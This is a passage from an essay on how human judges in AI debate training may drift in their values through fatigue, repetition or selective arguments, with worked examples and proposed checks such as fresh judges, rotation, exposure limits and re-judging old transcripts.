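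−10(1 − w) + 6w = 16w − 10,

so the ban comes out ahead if July gets more than 62.5% of the weight. Nothing in the calculation says what the weight should be. The scores also need a common scale. If one of July's points represents twice as much value as one of January's, the +6 becomes +12, and equal weights then favour the ban. Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves too much like other people, and that his method assumes we can compare values between selves in this way.

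These cases involve more drastic changes than most judges would undergo. A judge whose weight on tradition falls from 0.4 to 0.3 still shares most of her values with her earlier self. Both selves probably dislike changing their minds out of fatigue, and they can use that shared standard to assess what happened. But small changes can accumulate. The encyclopedia gives love as an example. Smiling at a new acquaintance, or having coffee or dinner with them, transforms nobody, but after some decades together a person may have quite different priorities. It would therefore be sensible to ask judges about changes every month, while their earlier and later selves still share most of their standards. The developer should also compare each answer with January's, because a judge can approve of every small step towards a view that she would have rejected at the start.

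### Reasons, pressure and omissions

The third test is how the change came about. Ruth changed her mind because of the evidence, and she would have kept her old view if it had pointed the other way. Tom's fatigue could have led him to accept almost any claim he heard often enough. A researcher could test for this by repeating a weak argument to one group of judges and a strong argument to another, equally often. If both groups changed their views by the same amount, repetition probably caused most of the change.

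Pressure doesn't have to involve false statements. Sharma and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Even if she knows all the facts, she may come under unconscious pressure in a discussion with an AI assistant to put economic needs above the environment. They would count her judgment as inauthentic because it doesn't come from her own values.

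Mei's case is harder because she may have heard only good arguments, fairly presented. Anyone who checked the transcripts one at a time would find nothing wrong. The selection of arguments over several months changed her, so the test would have to cover everything she read and which arguments were missing.

A deeper objection is that reasoning may not improve people's values. Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. A commenter under his post argued the opposite, that reflection can lead anywhere and instincts keep it in check. In the commenter's example, somebody's grand theory requires killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but killing them feels wrong. The test would pass a judge who followed the theory because arguments persuaded her, and fail one who rejected it without being able to say why.

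Training makes this objection more serious because it favors arguments that win. Tiny changes to a picture can often fool an image classifier, and an argument might exploit a similar flaw in human values without containing any step that a judge could identify as wrong. Dai notes that even an "aligned" AI system, one that is trying to do what people want, could speed up progress in a bad direction compared with a world without AI. A judge's reluctance may then be useful evidence, and a developer shouldn't dismiss it just because the judge can't explain or defend it.

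The test can also reject changes that most people would welcome. Many parents care more about children in general after having one of their own, although no argument persuaded them. A photograph of a caged hen might make a judge understand something she had known only as a statistic, or it might just upset her.

### Hearing the other side

Tom and Mei have heard the other side hundreds of times, but always from the same kind of debater. To test whether their new views survive a different kind of opposition, a developer needs arguments from elsewhere, such as an essay against the ban by someone who has never seen the debates. If the essay discusses what a state may make its citizens pay for, Mei will probably remember why she used to vote against the ban. Tom might also change back if he read it after a month's rest. Ruth should keep her view unless the essay shows that the evidence about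 hens is weaker than she thought.

The result also depends on the essay's writer and on the judge. A brilliant writer can talk people out of a sound view, and a stubborn judge can keep a bad one against any opposition. A comparison group helps with the first problem. Suppose 50% of judges who came to support the ban during the debates give it up after reading the essay, compared with 20% of people who have always supported it. The judges then hold the view less firmly than its supporters usually do. If 20% of both groups give it up, the judges hold it about as firmly as other supporters, but it could still be wrong, since people who grew up with a prejudice may hold that very firmly too.

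### Judges who end up agreeing

If people from different cultures and political camps judge the same debates and move towards the same view, they might be responding to something that doesn't depend on their original views. Evidence about animal minds could have this effect, since it gives a religious conservative and a secular progressive the same reason to change.

A shared cause that has nothing to do with good reasons could also make judges converge. Anyone who read Mei's debates might stop thinking about the limits of the state, and a mixed group of judges would then converge because they had all stopped considering the same thing. A developer can partly check for this by giving different groups of judges debates from separately trained debaters. If the groups still converge, the cause is less likely to be the habits of one set of debaters.

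Varying the debaters doesn't correct biases that nearly everyone has. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that discredit them. For instance, if selection made people favour their own species, judges from every culture might agree that hens count for little because they all inherited this bias. They argue that developers must confront such arguments to align AI systems with human values.

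Judges can also fail to converge without any of them having drifted. Ruth and another judge could both learn from the same evidence and still disagree about how much a hen's suffering matters compared with the price of food.

### Why an idealised judge doesn't settle it

On a popular view in ethics, what a person should value depends on what she would value under ideal conditions, such as having full information and unlimited time to think. A change in her values then counts as learning if it brings her closer to the views of her idealised self. This seems to avoid the choice between January's judge and July's, because the idealised judge's values set the standard for both.

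But someone has to choose the ideal conditions. If Mei read all the arguments about liberty before those about suffering, she might end up with different values than if she read them in the opposite order, even though she read everything either way. Her present self could choose the order, but she may be undecided or mistaken about how to think. Letting her idealised self choose is circular, because we don't know who that is until we have chosen the conditions. The idealised self's approval of the process that produced her doesn't help either, because brainwashing could also produce someone who approved of it.

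Imagining a better-informed version of the judge can still be useful. With more information, Tom would presumably correct any mistake he has made about hens. If nearly every plausible way of improving his thinking led him to oppose the ban, he would have good reason to worry about his vote. But if different improvements lead to different answers, a developer can't use this method to choose which answer to train on.

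### Fresh judges, rotation and limits

A developer can reduce the risk of drift without settling these questions. The simplest safeguard is to keep bringing in people who have never judged a debate. Judging debates can't have changed their values, so they provide a baseline for measuring changes in the experienced judges.

Replacing judges often requires more people and more training. A million debates require 1,000 judges if each decides 1,000 debates, but 20,000 if each decides 50. At four hours of training per person, the training time rises from 4,000 hours to 80,000. New judges will probably also miss tricks that experienced ones have learned to recognise. Ruth, who spent months learning about animal minds, would have to leave as her verdicts were becoming better informed.

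This safeguard misses changes to a judge's values that happen within a single debate, since these can also affect how a new judge votes. It also misses any influence the trained system has already had on the public from which new judges come, so it can't prevent the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

Rotation moves the same judges between topics, perhaps from moral debates to factual ones for a month. This gives temporary effects time to fade, and after the break Tom might notice that he is no longer sure why he supported the ban. The developer has to pay for the time judges spend learning each new subject. Rotation doesn't undo changes that last longer than the break, and if the debaters appeal to consequences on every topic, Mei still won't hear the considerations they leave out.

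A limit on exposure sets a maximum number of debates before a judge takes a break or leaves. Suppose again that each debate moves 0.02 of a judge's weight from tradition to suffering, 90% of the total survives until the next debate, and 0.11 is enough to change her verdict. Her shift right after debate *n* is

0.20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

That is about 0.104 after seven debates and 0.114 after eight, so the limit would be seven. If nothing faded, the limit would be five. The real numbers are unknown, so any limit a developer set today would be a guess. A very low limit costs almost as much as using fresh judges, stops judges from following a complicated question over many debates, and doesn't protect them from one exceptionally manipulative debate.

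### Hiding the judge from the debaters

Without information about a judge, debaters can't tailor their arguments to her particular weaknesses. Concealing her identity therefore weakens the feedback loop between her verdicts and the arguments she hears. Her verdicts and questions also reveal her values, so the developer would have to hide the verdicts from the debaters and have another model rewrite the questions in neutral language.

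Rewriting arguments may remove what a judge wanted to know. It also stops debaters from tailoring an argument in helpful ways, such as explaining an unfamiliar point in terms of something the judge already cares about. A judge who knows a lot about farming would have to sit through the same basic explanations of it as everyone else.

Tom's and Mei's changes would probably have happened anyway. Tom would have tired even if nobody had known who he was, and Mei stopped hearing some arguments because they lost in front of most judges.

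### Value questionnaires before and after

A developer could have judges complete a values questionnaire before their first debate and again every month. This takes little time, but judges may hide changes in their values if they think the developer will dismiss them for drifting.

Asking judges directly how much they have changed would be easier but probably less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people regarded unwanted changes as more drastic than changes they wanted. A judge who likes her new values may therefore say she has changed very little.

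Questionnaires are better at detecting drift in groups than in individuals. In the Belgian data on moral foundations, the typical error in one person's proportionality score was 0.57 standard deviations. A measured change includes the errors in two scores, so its typical error is √2 × 0.57, or about 0.81. An individual's score would have to change by roughly 1.6 standard deviations before a developer could be reasonably confident that the change was real. The average score of 100 judges would have to change by only about 0.16.

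A bigger problem is that Mei might give the same questionnaire answers in July as in January even though her judging has changed. She might still believe that the state should leave people free to spend their own money, but no longer think of that principle when she reads a debate. To detect this, a developer could give judges a transcript and ask which important considerations neither debater mentioned. If new judges typically named four and experienced judges only one, the debates would have narrowed the experienced judges' attention.

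Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill isn't always harmful. People who use GPS, for example, don't need to navigate by the stars. The researchers consider the loss disempowering only if a person needs the skill to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by her own values. Noticing what a debate has left out seems to be such a skill, at least for the debate's judge.

### Judging old transcripts again

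A developer can also put old transcripts in front of judges again. Since the arguments on the page stay the same, a change in the verdicts has to come from the people reading them. Suppose a group of judges reads a set of farming transcripts in January, before their first debate, and again in July, after hundreds of debates. Separate groups of newly recruited judges read the same transcripts in each of the two months. These are the percentages of verdicts for the ban:

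| Judges | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who worked through the six months | 60% | 72% | +12 |
| New judges | 60% | 61% | +1 |

The new judges had no exposure to the debates, so their one-point rise reflects chance or something that affected everyone, such as news about farming. Subtracting it gives

(72 − 60) − (61 − 60) = 11 percentage points,

which is the part attributable to exposure if the groups are comparable.

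The judges in July may not be the same people who judged in January. If 120 of 200 judges supported the ban in January and 33 opponents then quit, support would rise from 60% to 72% (120 of 167) without anyone changing their mind. The developer should therefore compare each remaining judge's July verdicts with their January verdicts. Recruitment can also change, for example if the second group of new judges comes from a different city.

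The 11-point result could also easily be due to chance if there were only 200 people in each of the four cells of the table and each gave one verdict, because the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. With 1,000 people in each cell, it would be about 6. Testing the same people both times should narrow the margin, because each person's two verdicts will tend to agree. But judges who remember a transcript may repeat their old verdict, which would hide a change. To avoid this, the developer can divide the transcripts at random into two sets and have half the judges read one set in January and the other in July, while the rest read them in the opposite order.

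The 11 points would still include both Ruth's learning and Tom's fatigue. The developer could give another group of new judges in July a neutral summary of the factual evidence the experienced judges had seen. If 67% of their verdicts then favoured the ban, compared with 61% without the summary, facts alone could account for about 6 of the 11 points. The other 5 might be drift, but experienced judges may also have become better at spotting weak arguments, or learned something about morality that a summary of facts can't convey. The developer could interview the judges who had switched and give them the essay against the ban.

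This check uses paid time without producing new training data, and it misses several kinds of drift. If the trained system had influenced the public, support among new judges might have risen to 70%, and the same subtraction would leave only 2 points. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out. A 12-point rise could come from 12 judges in 100 switching to support the ban, or from 20 doing so while 8 switched the other way. Counting the switches in each direction solves that problem, as long as the developer subtracts the number of switches expected from judge noise.

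Old transcripts could also hide a change in Mei. If they date from when debaters still discussed the limits of the state, reading them would remind her of that principle, and she might vote against the ban as she did in January. The developer would need to include some transcripts that leave the principle out and check whether new judges think of it when Mei doesn't.

Once she has the results, the developer might stop training on the experienced judges' recent verdicts about farming, or keep Ruth's and discard Tom's. Someone on her staff would then have to decide whose change counts as learning, probably after reading many of the same debates. Before the first debate, the staff could write down which causes of change they would accept. This would make it harder to adjust the rule to fit their new opinions, but the rule would also keep any prejudices they had when they wrote it.
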